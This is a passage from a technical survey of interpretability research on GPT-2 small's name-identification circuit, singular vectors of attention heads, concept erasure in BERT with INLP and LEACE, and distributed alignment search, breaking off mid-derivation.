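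The circuit is incomplete. The 26 heads preserved 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average. But when they removed all three name movers, the difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

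### What a head's weights allow it to read

A head's attention score for a query position i and a key position j is the dot product of a query and a key. Leaving out constants, it equals

(W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the stream vectors after LayerNorm. The query-key product W_QᵀW_K has 768 rows and 768 columns, but its rank is at most 64 because W_Q and W_K have only 64 rows each. Its singular value decomposition therefore splits the score into at most 64 terms:

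score = σ₁(u₁·xᵢ)(v₁·xⱼ) + … + σ₆₄(u₆₄·xᵢ)(v₆₄·xⱼ).

Each term multiplies the query token's value along one direction, u, by the key token's value along a partner direction, v, and by a gain. Suppose the gain is 2, the query token has value 3 along u, and two key tokens have values 1 and −1 along v. The term adds 6 to the first token's score and −6 to the second's. If both key tokens had value 1, the term would add 6 to both scores, and softmax would cancel the equal additions. A query direction can therefore shift attention between two tokens only if they differ along its partner direction. The position signal can work only if the stream vectors at "Mary" and "John" differ along key directions that match it.

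A separate product, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies. Here W_O is the matrix that writes the head's result to the stream. If Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, the head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

to the stream at position i. This value-output product also has rank at most 64, so the head can copy only part of what the stream contains. Wang and colleagues tested what the name movers copy by multiplying the stream vector at a name by W_O W_V, applying the final LayerNorm and unembedding, and checking whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

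### Matching one head's output with another's input

An earlier head can influence a later one through its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and the name circuit contains all three kinds. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, and the duplicate token heads change the S-inhibition heads' values. Heads that attend to the previous token change the keys of induction heads, which also supply the position signal. Elhage and colleagues proposed a score that measures composition from the weights alone:

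‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖).

W₁ is the earlier head's value-output product, and W₂ is the later head's matrix that receives the earlier head's output. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is zero if everything the earlier head can write lies in the null space of W₂.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that this score worked poorly in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads that interact in the name circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They got clearer results by splitting W₁ into its singular components and scoring each one separately. Each component writes along one direction u, and its singular value cancels out, so the score becomes ‖W₂u‖/‖W₂‖. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, this is about 0.036.

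One component of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above average when matched with name mover 9.9. The other S-inhibition heads also had one or two dominant components, and duplicate token head 3.0 had two that matched the S-inhibition heads. But Merullo and colleagues found no such outlier between a previous token head and an induction head, so not all communication between heads follows this pattern.

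They tested the components by setting one singular value at a time to zero and measuring how much more head 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the best-matched component of a single S-inhibition head usually cut this preference by 7 to 14%, although the effect for head 7.3 was weak. When they instead kept only the best-matched component in every S-inhibition head, the preference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value in each head lowered it to 0.04. How strongly a head writes along a direction is therefore a poor predictor of how much that direction affects a later head.

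To find out what these directions encode, Merullo and colleagues replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's output direction. Negative multiples made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and positive multiples made it attend less to the second, whichever name was the right answer. The direction therefore encodes a name's position, regardless of which name it is.

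Patching the S-inhibition components between sentences with different name positions reduced the average logit difference by 97.5% and changed the model's answer in 35% of cases. Makelov and colleagues got similar figures, 111.5% and 45.1%, with a direction computed from the gradient of the name movers' attention scores.

A signal confined to a few directions has limited capacity. In another task, a prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model must name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the S-inhibition heads' outputs along three component directions and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to. Each object had its own region of this three-dimensional space, but the regions began to break up when the list reached around nine or ten objects.

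Setting the outputs to the region for the correct object raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. But the experimenters supplied the correct object's position, so this shows only that the later layers can use the signal, not that the model can work out which region is correct.

### Which singular vectors a head uses on a given prompt

Composition scores depend only on weights, so they cannot show which directions a head uses on a particular input. Millidge and Black reported in 2022 that singular vectors of value-output products and MLP matrices are often interpretable, but they did not show this for query-key products. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) studied query-key products by computing the 64 terms of the attention score on real prompts.

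They classified the largest possible set of terms that summed to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. When a head put more than half its attention on one token, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, often two or three. S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. Previous token head 4.11 mainly used one, which makes sense if it only has to detect that two tokens are adjacent. The important terms were often not those with the largest gains. When the heads were not attending strongly to any token, they used completely different terms.

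The counts can understate how many terms affect a score. If the terms are 10, 3, 2, −1 and −4, the last four sum to zero, so the rule counts only the 10 as signal. The 3 and the 2 still affect the score, but the negative terms cancel them.

Interventions give better evidence that the selected directions affect the model's output. Franco and Crovella traced connections between heads by measuring how much each earlier head wrote along the directions that a later head was using, and keeping the largest contributors. For each connection, they subtracted the part of the earlier head's output along those directions from the stream, or added a second copy of it. With a few exceptions, subtracting it reduced the logit difference between the names and adding it increased the difference. Intervening on the input to a single later head typically changed the length of the stream vector by less than 1%.

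When filtered to the most frequent connections, the trace recovered 69% of the heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. About half the heads in the trace were not in that circuit. Some of these may be false positives, but others may be heads that path patching missed.

Splitting a single score has another weakness, because attention depends on how that score compares with other tokens' scores. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) therefore analysed relative attention, a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither relative attention nor the softmax. For each case of strong attention, Franco and Crovella looked for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace without which it would not have occurred. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026)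 have since introduced an improved version, ACC++.

### Why singular vectors might match features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated why a head's singular vectors should correspond to meaningful features, using a small artificial model whose features they could observe directly. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while an attention head learned to attend whenever one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head had only one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features.

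They also proved, more generally, that if the head should respond to feature x in the query token, the trained singular vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is the sum of ffᵀ over all features f that can appear there. When the features are spread evenly in all directions, this vector points along x. Otherwise it tilts away from features that overlap with x. For example, if the only two features are (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, a head that should respond to the first reads along (1, −1)/√2, which is perpendicular to the second. The direction a head reads can therefore differ from the direction that represents the feature. The difference was moderate in the artificial model, where the average cosine similarity between the two directions stayed above 0.75 even when the features were nearly as uneven as those in GPT-2's most uneven layer.

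Researchers do not know a real language model's features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features, a few terms should account for most of a head's relative attention. In Pythia-160M, the relative attention of heads in the name circuit became concentrated in fewer terms during training, and by the end one to four terms were typically enough to reproduce it. The trend disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the gains the same, so a few large gains cannot explain the concentration, which depends on how the weights line up with the activations. This result doesn't show that each singular vector represents a concept that people would recognise.

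### Several functions inside one name mover head

If a head reads several directions, it may do several jobs. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) looked for these jobs by assigning a mask value between 0 and 1 to every singular component of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices. Gradient descent adjusted the masks to keep the output probabilities close to the original while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero. In the value-output and MLP matrices, a component with a mask of zero took its value from a corrupted prompt, while in the query-key products it was removed.

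On the name task, about 9% of the components were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70, and the reduced model's answers matched the original's on 77% of prompts. On a task where the model completes a year with a larger number, under 5% of the components remained, and only 33% of answers matched. This second result hardly supports Ahmad and colleagues' description of the pruning's effect as minimal, although the match rate may be low partly because many numbers are correct.

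They then identified the functions of three components of name mover 9.6. One separates names from actions, averaging +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave". Another is high for names and low for words such as "the", and is often higher when a name first appears than when it is repeated. In one prompt, it was 5.22 at the first "Kevin" and 2.07 at the second. The third is very high at the first token of the text and near zero elsewhere, a pattern that also occurs in other heads.

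The evidence that these are separate functions is weak. The two components that respond to names have perpendicular directions, but their values probably rise and fall together on ordinary text, so they may contribute to the same function. The descriptions are also based on the components' values, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what each component causes. They have better causal evidence from a different task, where changing the strength of a direction switched the model's prediction between "he" and "she" every time.

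### Where singular vectors mislead

When two of a matrix's gains are equal, the singular vectors for those gains are not unique. For example, a matrix that doubles every vector in a plane has gain 2 along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. When the gains are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate the singular vectors a lot. Adding 0.01 to the top left entry of the doubling matrix makes its singular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), while adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries instead makes them (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. In both cases, only the plane that the vectors span is reliable.

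The experiments with the artificial model largely avoid this problem. When Franco and colleagues trained a head on several pairs of features, they gave each pair a different target score, which also made the gains different. Their random rotations of Pythia's singular vectors do not test for it either, because the rotations mix vectors with very different gains.

A query-key product also has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors. The left singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are the right ones. A head that responds to more than 64 features therefore cannot have a separate pair for each. Duplicate token head 3.0, for example, has to recognise repeats of any of thousands of tokens, and Franco and Crovella found that its scores are spread over many singular vectors. When the artificial model had more relevant features than the head had dimensions, some features shared singular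 vectors, although most singular vectors still matched a feature.

Finally, a direction that the weights can read may be dormant, or may vary only on inputs unrelated to the task. Merullo and colleagues found that a component of head 8.3 scores highly with name mover 9.9, but removing it changed 9.9's preference for the right name by less than 0.01. On other text, 8.3 attends to words that would fit what comes next, such as "pork" after "eating" but not after "drinking". Adding its output direction to the stream on such text had a slight and inconsistent effect on 9.9.

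### Dividing the stream into subspaces

Looking for whole subspaces avoids the ambiguity of individual vectors. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) presents a method that looks for them without labels or the model's weights. The method rotates the activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, each of which is a subspace. It then adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation lies close to at least one other.

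This works because a block that holds only one kind of information, such as the previous token, has few distinct values, so its activations are likely to have close neighbours. A block that mixes parts of two kinds of information has many more possible values, so its activations tend to lie further apart. If two blocks still share a lot of information, the method merges them.

Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces in GPT-2 small by patching them one at a time. If a single subspace holds a piece of information, patching it should have nearly all the effect. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one subspace has nearly all the effect. The subspaces averaged 0.71 over five tests and three versions of the score, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters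 of sparse autoencoder directions.

The method did less well on the signals that the name movers read. Its unadjusted score for the repeated name's position after layer 8 was 0.63, compared with 0.73 for the autoencoder clusters. For the name itself, the scores were 0.50 and 0.74. The method also starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it cannot isolate a single direction for name position.

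It can still separate broader kinds of information in larger models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict stored knowledge, such as one stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model repeated the prompt's version about 60% of the time. When they patched one 256-dimensional subspace with its values from a prompt about an invented person, the model repeated the prompt's version every time. Patching the same subspace from a prompt that disrupted only copying did not change how often the model answered from stored knowledge. This suggests that the subspace carries stored knowledge and is not needed for copying from the prompt.

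### Later heads together read the whole stream

A single head doesn't read most directions in the residual stream, but the later heads together may read nearly all of them. Makelov and colleagues checked this for the stream after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The three remaining layers contain 36 heads, whose query matrices have 2,304 rows in total, three times the stream's 768 dimensions. The researchers found that these rows together span every direction except the one that LayerNorm removes before any head reads the stream.

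A researcher therefore cannot dismiss any other direction in the stream at this point by claiming that no later component reads it. The finding is little evidence that the model uses a direction, since the gain along it may be tiny in every head. Even a strong query direction has no effect on attention if the key tokens do not differ along its partner direction.

For a more useful test on the name task, Makelov and colleagues considered only the three name movers, whose query matrices together read a 192-dimensional subspace. A direction outside this subspace cannot directly change the name movers' queries, although other components could still read it and pass on its effect. A random direction has, on average, about half its length inside the subspace, so a direction needs much more than half its length there to count as one the name movers specifically read.

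## Removing grammatical information from BERT by null-space projection

Researchers mostly started from GPT-2 small's weights to find out what its attention heads read. They can also start from a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They use a probe to find the directions that carry the property, remove those directions, and measure how much worse the model performs. The best-known experiments of this kind used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT processes a whole sentence at once and was trained to predict words that a mask token had replaced. The base version has 12 layers, and its activations have 768 entries.

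Removing grammatical properties from BERT's activations showed that a probe can accurately detect a property that BERT does not use to predict words. By 2020, researchers had trained accurate probes for many grammatical properties, and some took the probes' success as evidence that BERT used those properties.

### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), originally to remove gender from word vectors. It has four steps:

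1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. Its weights form a matrix C, with one row per label, or a single row for a yes-or-no property.
2. Multiply every activation by I − C⁺C, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Only the part of each activation in C's null space remains, so the classifier now gives every activation the same scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project onto its null space too.
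4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

One round is rarely enough. Suppose activations have two entries, the first entry and the label are each +1 or −1, and the second entry is their sum. The four possible activations, which we assume are equally common, are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) for label +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) for label −1. The classifier that separates the labels most widely subtracts the first entry from the second, which gives the label exactly. Projecting onto its null space produces (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) for label +1, and (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) for label −1. A new classifier can still get three of the four right by predicting +1 only when the entries exceed 1. The second round removes the one remaining direction, and every activation becomes (0, 0).

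This method uses the null space of the probe, which is calculated without the model's own weights. As the small example in the first section showed, a probe may use only a direction that the model's next matrix maps to zero. In that case, projecting onto the probe's null space removes everything the probe could use without affecting the model's next step. To learn whether the model uses the removed directions, a researcher has to run the rest of the model on the projected activations.

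### What BERT loses without grammar

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove information about each of six properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In their main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so it was right about 94% of the time before any removal. Removing hundreds of directions would harm almost any model, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

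| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation (such as subject or object) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type (such as person or place) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
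| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, yet removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. BERT's last layer therefore encodes phrase boundaries in a form that its prediction step does not seem to need. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a probe's accuracy does not establish that the model uses the information.

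The sizes of the drops are less informative, because the more directions were removed for a property, the larger the drop was. So Elazar and colleagues do not rank the properties by importance. For dependency relations, the random control did nearly as much damage as the real removal, so the evidence that BERT uses them is weak. The evidence that it uses parts of speech is much stronger.

BERT's mistakes also suggest that the removal affected its use of parts of speech. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy on masked words from 57% to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". At 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, it predicted a noun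 or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after.

As a further control, Elazar and colleagues retrained the prediction step with the correct labels as extra input. This raised accuracy to 97% for coarse parts of speech, slightly above the original level because the retraining itself helped. For dependency relations, accuracy recovered to only 74%, so INLP must have removed other useful information.

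### The smallest change that erases a property

INLP removes so many directions because it deletes whichever direction each classifier uses. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that linear erasure requires every label to have the same mean activation. A linear classifier's average score on a set of activations equals its score at their mean, so if the means are equal, it has the same average score on each label's activations. The losses used to train classifiers are usually convex, so spreading scores out around their average cannot reduce the average loss. With a convex loss, no linear classifier can therefore achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activation.

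This guarantee applies to the loss but not to every measure of success. Suppose a value is always 0 for one label, and for the other label it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 the rest of the time. The mean is 0 for both labels, but if the labels are equally common, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about measures of how well a score ranks examples.

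Many transformations equalise the means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For a property with two labels, it is

r(h) = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d,

where μ is the overall mean, d is the difference between the two labels' means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together. The fraction estimates how far h leans towards one label, after correcting for correlations between entries, and the formula subtracts that multiple of d. With more labels, LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that vary with the labels, and undoes the rescaling.

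In the example with four activations, the means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so d points along the second entry. A plain orthogonal projection sets that entry to zero, leaving (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for both labels, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE gets the label by subtracting the first entry from the second, then subtracts only that difference from the second entry. The activations become (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for both labels, with an average squared change of 1. The second entry keeps the part that the first entry predicts, which is unrelated to the label. INLP also made the labels indistinguishable, but it set every activation to (0, 0), with an average squared change of 3.

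### Repeating the experiment with smaller erasures

For a property with k labels, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase 18 coarse part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time, which took 17 directions, compared with 360 for INLP. Erasing the tags hurt word prediction most at layer 11 with LEACE but at layer 6 with INLP. Elazar and colleagues had used INLP and also found the largest effect at layer 11, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. The peak at layer 6 is therefore probably caused by removing so many directions.

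Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the original experiment on three of the six properties. The table shows word prediction accuracy after each removal, compared with 94.1% before any removal.

| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
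| Dependency relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

This time, INLP needed 779 directions for dependency relations and 765 for fine-grained parts of speech. The activations have 768 dimensions, so the random controls removed almost everything and did more damage than INLP. By the original standard, these results provide no evidence that BERT uses either property. LEACE and mean projection, the orthogonal projection that removes the differences between class means, each did more damage than their random controls for all three properties. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such projection could match many rounds of INLP with less distortion.

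The new results support the claim that BERT uses these properties, but the estimated effects are much smaller. Removing dependency relations lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points in the original experiment and by 7 with LEACE. Most of the original drop probably came from removing other information.

Random directions are also a weaker control for LEACE than they appear, because removing them changes activations less than LEACE does when it removes the same number of directions. The differences between class means tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, while activations vary little along most random directions. In the masked version of the experiment, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after removal was 0.97 to 0.99 for the random control and 0.86 to 0.93 for LEACE.

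*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses this by matching random erasures to real ones in energy, a measure of their size. In that study, erasing negation from BERT's layer 6 with LEACE lowered accuracy on a logical inference test from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it slightly improved performance on average across the deeper layers.

### Properties that occur together

A probe uses whatever helps it predict the label, including features that are only correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use correlated features even when the activations contain features that determine the label perfectly. Common training objectives favour the classifier that leaves the widest gap between labels, and using a correlated feature can widen that gap.

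They tested the consequences on classifiers that they knew did not use a certain concept, because it never varied in the training data. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Erasing negation should not have affected the classifier's accuracy, but whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data given to INLP, repeated projections eventually reduced its accuracy to chance. Amnesic probing would have led to the false conclusion that the classifier relied on negation.

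Comparing with random directions doesn't rule out an effect from a correlated property, because removing random directions doesn't selectively remove that property. Restoring the correct labels helps more, since it can reveal that the erasure removed something else. LEACE avoids the needless deletions of INLP, but it still removes correlated properties. If conjunctions tend to occur in the middle of sentences, the mean activations for different parts of speech will also differ in the position they encode, and LEACE has to erase that difference too. Researchers can choose examples in which the two properties vary independently, but only for properties they have thought of and labelled.

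### Information that survives or returns

Linear erasure can leave information that a nonlinear classifier can still recover. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. Some newer methods also target nonlinear information, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that the concept becomes harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions, so thorough erasure again risks removing other information. Belrose and colleagues suspect that it is infeasible in general to hide a concept from every possible nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the information.

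Even linear traces of a concept can survive, because LEACE equalises the class means only on the data used to fit it. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) found substantial leakage on new data, of speech sounds and speakers in a speech model and of gender and profession in a fine-tuned BERT.

Traces of information left after erasure undermine negative results, because a model that performs as well as before may be using them. Positive results still hold, since if erasure does more damage than a good control, the model was using something that the erasure removed. The problem is serious when researchers ablate only the single direction that a probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that a new probe trained on the ablated activations regained the original accuracy in every case tested. When Jiang instead used INLP and compared it with random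 subspaces of the same dimension, most of the model's task performance turned out to depend on representations that had seemed to have no causal role. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, also found that the information remained fully decodable after removing one direction, so it draws no causal conclusion from the model's unchanged behaviour.

Later layers can also restore information that an erasure removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the erasure. The later layers presumably rebuilt the information from nonlinear traces or from BERT's special tokens, which the projection didn't change. Later components may also compensate for the damage, as they do after other ablations.

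Belrose and colleagues responded to this problem with concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer. They fit LEACE at the first layer, ran the next layer on the erased activations, and repeated this through the last layer. INLP would do too much damage if applied at every layer. They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven LLaMA and Pythia models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.62. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 for random subspaces.

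Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on parts of speech. But Pythia's loss after scrubbing is too high for that to be the whole explanation. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone would give a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only its information about parts of speech should do better than that, so the scrubbing must have disrupted other computations too.

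### Activations with no natural counterpart

One possible reason for such disruption is that an erased activation may not correspond to any real input. The subject of "The boy with the keys locks the door" is singular, and changing "boy" to "boys" makes it plural, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. For similar reasons, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to its disease-detection data, where a symptom can be absent, and not to concepts such as gender and occupation, which have no "absent" value.

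Instead of erasing a property, an intervention can switch it to its other value. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on subject-verb agreement in BERT. They trained separate probes to check each intervention. Ideally, these probes would be fully confident in "plural" after a switch from singular to plural, and equally confident in both values after an erasure. They scored how close each method came to this ideal, from 0 to 1. They also scored how well each method preserved a second property, whether another noun in the sentence was singular or plural.

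INLP scored 0.33 for changing the target property in the last layer and 0.78 for preserving the other. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, scored 1.00 and 0.72. INLP may have removed the information despite its low score. Canby and colleagues point out that the probes used to check it were not trained on activations without grammatical number, so their outputs may have been unreliable.

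Barez and colleagues explain that erasing information tests what happens when the model loses it, while patching in another value tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

AlterRep still depends on a probe, and the probe's boundary may not match how the model uses the property. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by moving the activation in the direction that most increases the logit of "are" relative to "is". In Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M, this method changed the intended property while preserving others more reliably than earlier methods. But its success is weaker evidence about what the model uses, because a change chosen to favour "are" can succeed even if the model does not represent number along that direction.

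## Two directions for name position in GPT-2 small, and the dispute over one of them

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction by adjusting it until patching along it changes a model's output in a predicted way. Makelov and colleagues used it to look for name position in GPT-2 small and found two directions that shift the model's answer. They accepted one as part of the model's mechanism but called the other an illusion, because most of its effect depends on variation in a null space. The developers of DAS reject that label, and much of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a direction.

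### How DAS learns a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS to test whether a network follows a simple algorithm that a researcher has written down. Such an algorithm has intermediate variables, for example whether the repeated name in a sentence comes first. Earlier methods assumed that each variable had its own group of neurons, but DAS can also find a variable that many neurons carry jointly. The search has four steps:

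1. Choose a variable and a number of dimensions, and collect pairs of inputs, A and B.
2. Use the algorithm to work out what the output on B would be if the variable had its value from A.
3. Rotate the activations on both inputs, replace the first few coordinates of B's activation with A's, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the predicted one, adjust the rotation by gradient descent, and repeat from step 3. The network's own weights stay fixed.

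With one dimension, DAS learns a single direction v, and the third step is the same as patching from A into B along v.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its hidden units are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. On the inputs (1, 1), the units are 0.60 and 1.28, so the answer is "true". On (0, 1), they are −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is "false".

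Patching h₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) makes the units add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". If h₁ stored the first input, the answer would change to "true". The hidden activation's value along the direction (0.94, 0.34) is exactly x₁, so patching along that direction does change the answer to "true", with the units becoming 0.60 and 1.28.

The usual score for a learned subspace is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% in two experiments. In one, a small network judged whether two pairs of items had the same relation, equal or unequal, and DAS found where the network stored each pair's relation. In the other, a language model judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The subspace in this second experiment stored the two words separately,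 not the relation between them, so even a perfect score can leave unclear what a subspace represents. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that under DAS, a low training loss still counts as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

### Where Makelov and colleagues looked for name position

In the name task, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the repeated name's position to name movers in layers 9 and 10. The repeated name comes either first or second, so a single direction could carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues trained two directions at the last token of the prompt. The stream direction is in the residual stream after layer 8, and the MLP direction is in the neuron activations of layer 8's MLP, just before the down-projection.

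Both places come after the heads that write the signal and before the heads that read it. But the signal can bypass the MLP through the skip connection, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP, so a direction in the MLP that seemed to carry name position would be suspicious.

Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a few hundred pairs of prompts from two sentence templates and tested it on a third template with new names, objects and places. The training maximised how much the logit of the name the model should give after the patch exceeded the logit of the other name.

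The tests patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John were working at the office. John decided to give a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". A successful patch reverses the position signal, so the model should now answer "John", which is wrong. Let D be the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. The main metric is the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

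FLDD = 1 − D after the patch / D before the patch.

D averages about 3.3 without a patch. A patch that lowers it to 1.65 has an FLDD of 50%, one that lowers it to 0 has an FLDD of 100%, and one that lowers it to −3.3 has an FLDD of 200%. The FLDD is negative if the patch strengthens the preference for the right name.

The second metric is interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicts the repeated name. (In the ICLR 2024 version of the paper, it is instead the share of patches that reverse the order of the two names' logits, but the reported figures are the same.) Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because several heads write the position signal, so changing one component can shift the logits considerably without changing the answer.

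### A network with three hidden units

To show how a misleading direction can arise, Makelov and colleagues built a network that copies its input. It multiplies a number x by w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden activation (x, 0, x). The output is the dot product of this activation with w₂ = (0, 2, 1), which is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second is 0 on every input, but changing it would change the output, so it is dormant. The third carries x from the input to the output. The table shows what happens when we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

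| Direction of the patch | Hidden activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the first or second unit alone has no effect, but patching along their sum has the same effect as patching the third unit. The values along (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so patching adds 4/√2 times this direction, which is 2 for each of the first two units. The second unit becomes 2, a value it never takes on any input. Since its weight is also 2, this adds 4 to the output.

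The same happens for any pair of inputs. Patching from x′ into x along this direction gives

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The third unit still holds x throughout. Someone who saw only the outputs could conclude that the first two units carry the input to the output, although neither does so in an ordinary run.

### How a null space can contribute to a patch

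Any direction v among an MLP's neurons splits into a part n in the null space of the down-projection W and a part r in its row space. Let Δ be the activation on A minus the activation on B. Patching from A into B along v adds (v·Δ)v to the activation, which changes the output of W by

(v·Δ)Wv = (n·Δ + r·Δ)Wr.

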